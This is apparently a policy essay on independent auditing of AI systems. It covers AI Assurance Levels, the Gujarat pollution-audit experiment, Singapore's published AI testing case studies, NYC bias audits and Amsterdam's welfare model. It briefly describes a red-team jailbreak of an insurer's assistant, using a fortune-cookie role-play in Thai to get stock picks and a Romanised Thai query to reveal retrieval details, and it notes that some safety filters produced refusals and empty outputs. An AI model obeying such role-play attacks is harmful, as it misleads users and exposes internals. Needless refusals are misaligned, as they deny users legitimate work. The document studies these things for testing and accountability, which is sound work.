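A reader of an audit report also needs to know how hard the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose in January 2026. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, had just founded AVERI, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported. The levels apply to companies that develop frontier models, and the costs are very rough estimates:

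| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
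| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision they ask about | Several million dollars a year | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them, while at level 2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. For example, they might repeat a sample of the company's tests to check whether it reported only the favourable results. Independence requirements also get stricter, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

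Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly.

The levels are still a proposal, but the law is moving towards compulsory audits. According to MINT Research, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that from 2028 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. August's double-blind pilot tested one way to give auditors secure access, but it covered one small model, far short of the company-wide access that the higher levels require.

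Most tests in Singapore's pilot would fall well short of the effort required for even level 1. This may be reasonable for a staff chatbot, and few deployers could pay $300,000 for a test. They could still use the idea behind the levels. For example, a published test of a hospital's summariser could state what the tester saw, what the tester accepted without checking and which problems the test could not have found.

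### The Gujarat experiment

There is little evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors. The clearest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, run with the state's environmental regulator.

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

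The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities over two years. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

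The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers took repeat readings at a sample of these plants too.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false figures. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

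The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement can't have come simply from using better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this drop, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from plants far above it. Those plants risked the most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst cases.

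Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they didn't test this through random assignment.

Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now picks the auditors and that plants pay a fixed cost. The polluters are therefore paying for their audits again, but they can't choose a lenient auditor or bargain over the price. In August 2026, Brundage suggested the same rule for AI, that "auditees can pay but not select".

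### How far Gujarat's lesson applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors already had a form of accreditation, which is the most relevant detail for Singapore. Each team needed suitable degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate for false reporting. The same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. A lack of skill therefore can't explain most of the false readings, and a programme that checked only competence would have missed the problem.

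The remedy used in pollution auditing is harder to copy in AI testing. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar figures, and the law sets the emissions limit. Two competent AI testers may choose different questions and judges, and the institutes of Singapore and Korea got different scores for the same agents on the same tasks. If a regulator paid testers according to how closely a second test agreed with theirs, it might punish an honest firm for using a different method.

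Random assignment would also need some adjustment, because it could give a hospital's summariser to a firm that knows nothing about medicine. An organiser could draw at random from the firms accredited for that kind of work, but with five firms on the list, only one or two may qualify. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which would suit complicated AI systems too.

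Gujarat's audits were compulsory and the reports went to a regulator, so a plant that polluted too much needed a false report to hide it. Most AI testing is voluntary, though New York City, for example, requires bias audits of hiring software. A deployer that dislikes its results can usually keep them private without needing the tester to falsify anything. Assigning testers at random would do little to prevent this unless the deployer also had to publish the results or send them to a regulator.

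Repeat checks are the easiest part to transfer. A second firm could rescore a random 20% of the answers or agent logs from a test, using the same criteria. Both firms would be judging identical material, so a large gap between their scores would point to careless or lenient scoring. Checking whether the original questions were too easy would need a separate review of the test data.

### When clients pay their auditors

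In other fields, too, companies normally pay the accountants who audit their books, the laboratories that test their products and the security firms that try to break into their networks, and many people rely on the results. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, clients hired their auditors directly. Investors still read company accounts, which they would not do if payment by the client made every report worthless.

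Defenders of this arrangement point to the rules around it. An accountant who signs a false report may face a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of a licence, and a firm with many clients risks its reputation if it signs one to please a single client. American rules also restrict what else auditors can sell to their clients. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a body in 2002 to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and they cite research in which audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

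This is a strong argument against banning client payment outright. Under central funding, somebody still has to collect the money and choose the testers, and a government that wants to promote its AI industry isn't neutral either. Reputation can also help. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, even in Gujarat.

But the reply depends on enforced rules. Gujarat had penalties for false reporting, but auditors ignored them because hardly anyone checked their readings. Credit rating agencies were few and well known, yet before the 2008 financial crisis they gave unreliable ratings to the issuers who paid them. AI testing currently has even less protection, with few compulsory audits, no standard contracts and hardly any bodies that can strike off a dishonest firm.

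Singapore is better placed than most to change this, because the AI Verify Foundation can refuse to renew an accreditation. The first five accreditations come up for renewal in October 2027. If, before then, the foundation had a second firm rescore a sample of each tester's recent work, it would have evidence of how the testers behave when a client is paying them.

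## How a published case study is made and what it leaves out

A second check on a tester's work would help the public only if somebody published the outcome. In Singapore's programmes, the deployer and the tester normally keep the test results to themselves and prepare a case study for publication. Its gaps come from both the programme's rules and template and the two firms' own choices.

### From application to publication

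A company that wants to join Singapore's Sandbox submits an expression of interest, which the organisers assess. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the organisers then introduce deployers to testers, and each side chooses its partner after commercial discussions. The pair has three months to finish the tests and write a report, which it submits to the organisers for publication. In the 2025 pilot, some pairs formed without the organisers' help.

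The organisers don't charge for introductions or guidance, and in 2025 they were working on a subsidy to cover part of the testers' fees. The AI Verify Foundation warns in its guide for applicants that testers may treat the Sandbox as a source of business, especially if they have already done one test for free. Publicity is probably one of the main rewards for a tester that waives its fee, so it has a reason to want a case study that reads well.

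The rule on results matters most. In the pilot, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation "sought no access to the actual results". In the Sandbox, the results are confidential to the deployer and the tester, and the organisers see them only if a participant requests it and they agree. Participants publish "limited details (not actual test results)" in a set format. Confidentiality probably makes deployers more open with their testers, but the organisers can't compare the text with the results, so they can't tell if a pair has left out its worst finding.

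The template has seven headings: the industry and use, how the application works, the risks, the test design, how the testers carried out the tests, practical difficulties, and the effort involved. Under the fifth heading, participants should explain the thresholds they used to tell good results from bad. No heading covers the faults the tester found, the changes the deployer made or the risks nobody tested, so a deployer and tester could complete the template without mentioning any faults in the product.

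The AI Verify Foundation has another form for organisations that want to describe their experience with its AI Verify toolkit. It includes the question "Would you recommend AI Verify?", which invites praise. But unlike the Sandbox template, it also includes a question about any action the organisation took after testing.

Participants are responsible for producing the case studies, but readers will find it hard to establish who wrote a particular one. The 2026 case studies on Jingjai and MangaChat, for example, carry the foundation's copyright notice and name no author. The published steps don't include formal approval by both firms, although the firms presumably agree to the text they submit. In the pilot, some testers worried about revealing too much about their methods or the applications' internal design. The foundation took these worries into account when it drafted its main report,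 but readers can't tell what it removed.

Testers can also promote the work on their own websites. Resaro's page on its test of LawNet AI lists three risks and three lessons, then describes the firm's testing platform and its work for defence and government clients. Resaro says it used its quality index to grade each application it tested in the Sandbox, but the page doesn't include LawNet AI's grades.

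### Authorship in the British collections

Organisations that want to appear in the UK portfolio contact DSIT, which says it does not endorse them or their techniques. But DSIT does map each technique to the principles in the government's white paper on AI regulation, such as fairness and accountability. A buyer could mistake this mapping for evidence that a product is fair, when it only shows which principles the technique relates to. The ten example titles on the *Document type* page all begin with an organisation's name, so the list resembles a trade catalogue.

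The AI Airlock programme is clearer about authorship. In July 2026, the MHRA published a 160-page collection of reports on seven medical products. According to a notice on the first page, the participants ran the tests and wrote the reports, and the contents aren't the regulator's policy. The MHRA drew the findings together in a separate programme report. For three of the seven products, the findings section covers workshop discussions, so not every report necessarily describes a technical test.

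One of the reports is by TORTUS AI, whose product, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The company self-certified it as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. The project examined what might push such a product into a higher class, and the company had an interest in the answer. But TORTUS AI also points out that no approved body oversees how makers of self-certified devices monitor them after release, which is an awkward point for one of those makers to raise.

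### Six accounts compared

The table below compares five Singapore case studies with the executive summary of TORTUS AI's report. They came from leads and search results, not random sampling, and none is from the UK portfolio. The comparison can therefore show what kinds of gaps occur but not how common they are.

AIDX tested three of the five Singapore products: MangaChat's chatbot, AGILTrust and UltraScale. The AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* describes a platform from ST Engineering, a defence and engineering group. The platform analyses news and other media for misinformation and predicts how audiences will react. The Foundation's *UltraScale No-code AI-powered RAG Platform* covers a product from the company ultra mAInds that searches an organisation's data and translates its documents.

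| Case | Number of tests | Scores | Pass mark for the application | Agreement between LLM judge and people | Faults found | Changes after testing | Named author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changi summariser, 2025 | About 100 reports | Withheld | None | No LLM judge described | Described without numbers | Suggestions only | None |
| UltraScale, 2025 | 997 sentences and about 160 safety prompts per language | None | None; thresholds for human review have no values | None | Delays, unstable connections and failed translations | None | None |
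| Jingjai, 2026 | 1,276 | Comparisons without figures | None | No LLM judge described | Described, with two example replies | None | None |
| MangaChat, 2026 | 1,070 benchmark prompts; no total for the other tests | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| AGILTrust, 2026 | None | None | None | None | Refusals and empty outputs, without numbers | None | None |
| TORTUS, 2026 (summary) | None | Yes | None | None | Yes, with rates | None | TORTUS AI |

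The gap in the judge column is the hardest to excuse. AIDX's staff reviewed all the automated results for both MangaChat and AGILTrust, so the firm could have calculated how often its LLM judge agreed with the reviewers. Publishing that figure would have revealed little about either product but would have helped other testers decide how far to trust a similar judge. Ideally, the staff would have marked the answers before seeing the judge's marks, since people who only approve or correct a mark tend to agree with it.

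The AI Verify Foundation's account of MangaChat mentions that the judge was less reliable on replies that needed clinical judgement. It explains the scoring scales in some detail but doesn't give the chatbot's scores. A parent or school can learn that AIDX tested the replies to different expressions of suicidal feelings, but not whether the replies were good. The account also lists as a lesson that some failures appear only when a conversation moves from one stage to the next, but it gives no example.

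For AGILTrust, AIDX ran the same tests with safety filters from two suppliers, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Virtue AI. It compared them by their "Safety Rate", the percentage of test cases that triggered none of the risks defined in advance. The firms publish neither rate and don't name the better filter. They also leave unclear how they counted empty outputs, which could change the winner. Imagine that filter A blanks 30 of 100 analyses and lets five biased ones through, while filter B blanks none and lets ten through:

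| How the tester counts a blank output | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| As a pass | 95% | 90% |
| Left out of the calculation | 65 of 70, or 93% | 90% |
| As a failure | 65% | 90% |

Filter A ranks first by the first two methods, although an analyst using it would get no answer almost a third of the time. Another company could copy AIDX's comparison and choose the wrong filter by counting missing answers differently.

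### Failures with and without numbers

Of the five Singapore cases, the AI Verify Foundation's account of Jingjai is the most candid about faults. Jingjai, KBTG's assistant, is supposed to give employees facts about insurance and benefits, without advice. When Vulcan told it in Thai to act as a fortune cookie writer and include the best shares to buy, it named specific securities. In reply to a question in Romanised Thai, it began to describe how it prepares its answers and retrieves information, which could help an attacker. The account includes shortened versions of both exchanges, so readers can judge how serious the faults are.

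However, the case study does not give the success rates behind its finding that attacks in Thai worked slightly more often than attacks in English. Vulcan's 1,276 test cases included 319 for each of the four ways of writing. If 32 attacks had succeeded in English and 41 in Thai, the rates would be about 10% and 13%. If the two sets were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The warning that the sample was limited is welcome, but readers need both rates to judge how reliable the finding is.

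The account recommends independent multilingual testing, stronger controls and closer monitoring. This advice may well be right, but it is also what you would expect from Vulcan, which sells testing, safety filters and monitoring software. KBTG's experts worked on the project for about four weeks, including some time after Vulcan's tests, but the account doesn't mention whether KBTG fixed either fault.

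TORTUS AI's summary gives figures for a safeguard called the Shell, which looks for and reduces made-up content in draft notes. In simulated data, the Shell cut the share of text chunks in which the product drifted beyond its intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3%, a reduction of 86%. In real use, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%, a reduction of 55%. The simulated results alone would have made the safeguard look far more effective than it was in real use.

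The remaining 1.3% may also matter more than it seems. If a note had 30 chunks and each had an independent 1.3% chance of a problem, about a third of notes would contain at least one affected chunk. The share would be lower if problems cluster in a few notes. Either way, the clinicians who review each note would want to know how many problems to expect.

TORTUS AI also reports that a second safeguard, designed to block instructions that conflict with the product's purpose, worked in simulation but had limited impact in real use. The company thinks this is because real users rarely attempt such attacks. In the simulated data, the second safeguard also slightly reduced the Shell's benefit. The report's appendices include the company's prompt for measuring drift, so another team can inspect the wording or try it on its own product.

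### What a close reading can reveal

A detailed description of a test can show its limits even without scores. Ultra mAInds chose to test translation partly because UltraScale can translate technical documents while preserving their layout. But AIDX tested the application on single sentences from a public benchmark, which have no layout to preserve. Even if the scores had been published, they would have measured the accuracy of the translations but not layout preservation, the feature that sets the product apart.

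The one-page summary of the UltraScale case is also misleading about safety, because it makes the tests sound much harder than they were. It describes a success rate "in the face of adversarial prompts", which sounds like red-teaming. According to the full account, the tests involved neither red-teaming nor prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input.

Even the number of translations is uncertain. The account gives a total of 997 sentences in eight languages, with each sentence translated into the other seven. If 997 is the total for all eight languages, AIDX collected about 7,000 translations, which would have taken about seven hours at the reported speed of about 1,000 an hour. If there were 997 sentences in each language, it collected about 56,000, which would have taken more than two days.

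Such questions are hard to settle now because AIDX's policy was to delete all the test data and results once the project ended. The policy protects the client's confidentiality, but a second firm can't rescore the answers unless ultra mAInds kept a copy. Ultra mAInds was more open about its risks than about its results. The published account includes a risk profile in which AIQURIS rated several legal risks as critical and warned of insufficient audit trails.

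### Which tests never become case studies

Accurate case studies can still give a false picture if firms with bad results are less likely to publish. Suppose 100 firms test their applications and 30 find a serious fault. If five of those 30 firms publish a case study, and 35 of the other 70 do, then 12.5% of the published case studies (five of 40) involve a serious fault, although 30% of the firms found one.

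The size of this distortion depends on the difference between the two groups' publication rates. It is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of cases with a fault divided by the number without one:

odds among published cases = odds among all tests × (publication rate with a fault / publication rate without a fault)

In the example, the odds of a serious fault among all tests are 30/70. Firms with a serious fault publish in 5 of 30 cases and the others in 35 of 70, so the first group's rate is a third of the second's. Multiplying 30/70 by one third gives 1/7, or one published case with a serious fault for every seven without. A difference between the two groups' publication rates misleads readers more than a low overall rate. If both groups published 10% of the time, readers would see far fewer case studies, but about 30% of them would involve a serious fault, the same share as among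 all tests.

Case studies that leave out faults make the published record even more misleading. If two of the five firms with a fault left it out of their published case studies, readers would learn of only three faults in 40 cases, or 7.5%.

In Singapore, there is no sign that firms tested their applications and then refused to publish. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) gives a total of 30 applications tested, and the foundation's compendium lists 30 case studies. However, the totals would also match if the organisers counted only projects that reached publication. Neither source gives the number of firms that applied, were turned away or dropped out.

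Selection can also happen earlier, when companies decide whether to apply, and this could make the applications in the collection either better or worse than average. A company that expects to do well has more to gain from a public test, but one that is worried about its product may join to get expert help. The Sandbox also favours new kinds of application, which may be harder to get right.

Four of the 30 deployers are anonymous: a manufacturer, an insurer, a wealth management firm and a retailer. Anonymity can reduce selection by letting a company describe faults it would otherwise keep to itself, but it also means customers can't connect the account with the product they use.

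### What a case study can support

Readers can draw several conclusions from a case study, and each needs different evidence. The table sets them out roughly from the easiest to the hardest to support:

| Claim | What a reader needs to see | Support in the five Singapore accounts and TORTUS AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The method is feasible | A description of a completed test | All six |
| It cost this much | Time and money spent by both sides | Staff time for both sides in three, partial figures in two |
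| It found faults | Examples or counts | Clear in three, limited in two, none for MangaChat |
| The system met its threshold | A pass mark and a score to compare with it | None |
| The system is safe in use | Evidence from live use, including any harm | None, though TORTUS AI has some data from live use |
| The practice is typical | A representative sample of organisations | None |

The Changi case is solid evidence that such testing is feasible. The hospital and its tester turned a clinical guideline into code and checked about 100 reports against it. Case studies are also useful for the practical difficulties they report. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Vulcan did not anticipate that sending a large number of prompts to a manufacturer's chatbot would affect the protections against attacks that flood a system with traffic. Other testers can avoid this problem by agreeing on the number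 of prompts with the client's IT department beforehand.

The figures for time and cost are helpful but difficult to compare. Changi and SoftServe spent about 30 hours in total. On AGILTrust, ST Engineering spent 18 days and AIDX spent another 29, seven of them running the tests. On MangaChat, AIDX spent 20 days, three of them running tests, but the account omits MangaChat's own time. The UltraScale account itemises computing costs of 520 Singapore dollars and leaves out staff costs because the testers waived them. A company could use these figures to plan its staff's time, but not to work out what a tester would charge.

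Readers cannot check from any of the accounts whether a system met its threshold. The Sandbox template covers thresholds, and the MangaChat and AGILTrust accounts explain when a single test case counts as a failure. For example, MangaChat's chatbot failed an alignment case if it agreed with a false statement about the rules in any of up to three attempts. But neither account states how many failed cases would have been too many for the whole application.

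TORTUS AI comes closest to supporting a claim of safety in use because it reports rates from real consultations, but it measured what was in the notes, not whether any patient was harmed.

The claim that a practice is typical, unlike the others, concerns organisations in general and not one system. A test could be excellent, and the product safe, even if few other organisations run such a test. To find out what deployers normally do, a researcher would have to survey a random sample of them, including those that do no testing.

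### Why the organisers accept the gaps

The organisers can fairly reply that they set out to share methods, not to rate products. The AI Verify Foundation says the pilot focused on how deployers saw their risks, how testers designed and carried out the tests, and what both sides learned. The case studies do reasonably well by that standard, but the organisers never offered them as safety certificates.

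Confidentiality also probably makes it easier to recruit firms. A hospital that publishes an error rate could face alarmed patients and lawsuits, which a rival that does no testing would avoid. There is little direct evidence for this effect. The closest is from the Hiroshima process, where, according to the OECD, participants argued that ranking their reports could deter organisations from taking part. However, they were objecting to rankings rather than to publishing results, and they had a stake in the matter because their own reports would have been ranked.

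But readers need some results to make use of a shared method. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the Changi test included comparing the hospital's existing automatic score with SoftServe's method. The published account doesn't give the outcome, which would have interested any hospital with the same scoring tool. Likewise, AGILTrust's readers can't tell whether AIDX's tests were sensitive enough to distinguish the two filters.

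Some firms have disclosed more. TORTUS AI released its rates under its own name, and KBTG, part of a large bank, allowed two embarrassing replies to appear under its name. Both volunteered, so their example doesn't show that every company would accept the same terms, but it does suggest that a rule against asking for any results is stricter than it needs to be.

### A better template

The participants in the Hiroshima process suggested structured answers and a shared glossary to make reports easier to compare, as the OECD notes. Both would help with case studies. A glossary could settle whether a blank output counts towards a safety rate, and fixed fields would make omissions visible. The following entries describe an invented test of a council's housing chatbot:

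| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.3, with the system prompt and documents of 4 March |
| Authorship | The tester wrote the text; the council removed the wording of one attack |
| Payment | The council paid the tester, which does no other work for it |
| Access | Questions, answers and search results, but no logs from live use |
| Risks not tested | Data leakage, for lack of time |
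| Pass mark | No more than 5% wrong answers, set on 1 March |
| Result | 12 wrong answers in 380 (3.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 5.4%) |
| Check on the LLM judge | People marked all 380 answers without seeing its marks; it caught 10 of the 12 wrong answers and passed 357 of the 368 correct ones |
| Worst failure | It told a tenant that they had 28 days to appeal, when they had 14 |
| Changes and retest | The council replaced an old leaflet; the chatbot then got 2 of 120 new questions wrong |

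A reader can see that the chatbot met its pass mark, but also that the test was too small to rule out a true error rate slightly above 5%. The entry on the worst failure shows how serious a single error could be, which the error rate doesn't measure. A tenant who trusted the wrong deadline could lose their right to appeal.

Testers should already have most of this information, so completing the fields would take little extra work. The template should let a company that can't publish a score answer "tested, result withheld" rather than "not tested". In most of the six accounts, readers have to guess which of the two a missing figure means. Some fields, particularly the version, the risks not tested and the check on the judge, should be compulsory even when the scores are secret, because they reveal little that a competitor or attacker could use.

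The organisers could also collect a few facts from every pair in confidence and publish only the totals. They might report that 40 pairs started, 34 finished, 30 published and 11 of the 34 found a fault serious enough to delay a launch. Such figures would show how far the published cases differ from the rest without exposing any company. The organisers do not now ask for results, so they would have to start asking each pair a few yes-or-no questions. They would also have to avoid breaking the totals down too finely, since a figure for hospitals would identify the hospital if only one had taken part.

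## What outside checks found when they tested organisations' claims

Singapore's organisers can't compare a case study with the test results behind it, but outsiders have checked some claims elsewhere. Students searched employers' websites for the bias audits that a New York City law requires, journalists obtained a welfare model from the city of Amsterdam, and researchers tried a sepsis predictor on their own hospitals' patients. When a check gives a worse figure than the organisation's own, the organisation may have reported falsely, or it may have reported an honest result that did not hold for other people or under another definition. The remedy depends on which explanation the evidence supports.

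### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80, which is the threshold in America's four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.50 could comply by publishing that figure.

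When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and 16 of them are men, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview.

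For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for these employers' audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students and researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), and only 11 employers had published both.

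The 95% of employers with missing audits may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, that it thinks the law doesn't apply, or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

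Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. That employer was complying without publishing anything, and the law had arguably changed its behaviour more than that of an employer that published an audit and kept using its tools.

The audits that employers did publish looked favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios, or about 2%, below 0.8. (The paper also gives 96% as the share above 0.8, which doesn't quite match.) But some auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not answer when they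 contacted it, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason to withhold it. The fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, but a discrimination lawsuit that used the published audit as evidence could cost far more. As with case studies, the published results may therefore look better than all the results together.

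### What the published audits contained

A larger review, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more low ratios. Researchers from three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, collected 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

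This figure conflicts less with the earlier 2% than it seems to, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. An audit covers many groups, including combinations such as Black women. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 3.5% chance of falling below 0.8, it would have about an even chance of containing at least one below that threshold. Neither figure measures how many tools discriminate unlawfully, since failing the four-fifths rule is only a reason to investigate further.

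Some audits revealed almost nothing about the hiring tool. In 16% of the published reports, the auditor used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few records. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives every group roughly the same scores, so the impact ratios did not measure the hiring tool. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

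For audits based on real applicants, the rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit. One employer might interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 80, so a pooled ratio may not describe either one well.

Missing information about applicants was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of the group, and *x* applicants have missing data, then:

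s / (n + x) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90 for women. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected all 40 women instead, the ratio would be 1.21. The data are consistent with ratios from 0.64 to 1.21, so publishing only 0.90 suggests more precision than they support.

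By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it, so it could be too high or too low.

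Some auditors and vendors were much more confident. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

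These firms may well have met the law's definition of independence. Under the city's rules, hosted by American Legal Publishing, an auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules bar a vendor from auditing its own product, but they do little to change the incentives of a firm that hopes for next year's contract.

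### The audit of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an official who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

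The 17 cases are only potential violations, because a reviewer who sees only a company's website may not know whether the law covers its tool. Even if half of them were not violations, the city would still have missed most of the rest. Its staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department expected complaints to alert it to further cases. The Comptroller's auditors tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants were also unlikely to know they had something to complain about, since trained students given half an hour often couldn't find a notice.

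The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The demonstrations could help most, because they would let officials see how an employer uses a score. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to expect stronger enforcement. DCI sells these bias audits and DLA Piper sells legal advice on the law, so both firms gain if employers are worried.

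The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that algorithmic decision-making is among the priorities of the department's commissioner, Sam Levine. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff should help the city find missing audits, but the rules allow auditors to use test data, so extra staff can't make a random-number test informative.

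### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag social assistance applications for closer review. Officials believed it could help prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights. The city tested the model more seriously than many of New York's employers seem to have tested their systems, and then stopped using it.

According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use, the model used 15 pieces of data about each application. It had learned from past cases which patterns tended to lead to an investigation. It labelled each new application as worth investigating or not, and an employee of the city's enforcement team checked the result. The entry announced a live pilot from April to July 2023, before the pilot's outcome was known. The city promised to decide afterwards whether the new method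 was better for its citizens.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. In response to a public records request, the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, which is far more than readers of the Singapore case studies receive. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries the 2025 investigation on its website, reports that the city revised the model after it gave biased results in early tests. The Fund says that some biases, including one against women, were still present in the live pilot, and that the city scrapped the system.

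A correction can work on old data and fail on new applicants. Past cases include only the problems that investigators looked for and found, so a model trained on them may learn the investigators' habits along with the signs of error. A change that reduces mistakes for one group can also increase them for another. Suppose the revised model wrongly flagged 10% of honest men and 10% of honest women in the old data. If women who applied during the pilot more often had irregular part-time earnings, and the model treated irregular earnings as suspicious, it might wrongly flag 15% of the honest women but still 10% of the honest men.

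An employee's check does not fully repair such a mistake. The employee can clear an honest woman, but only after she has gone through an investigation that a man in a similar position might have avoided. Because the pilot involved real applications, some people probably went through such investigations so that the city could learn about the model.

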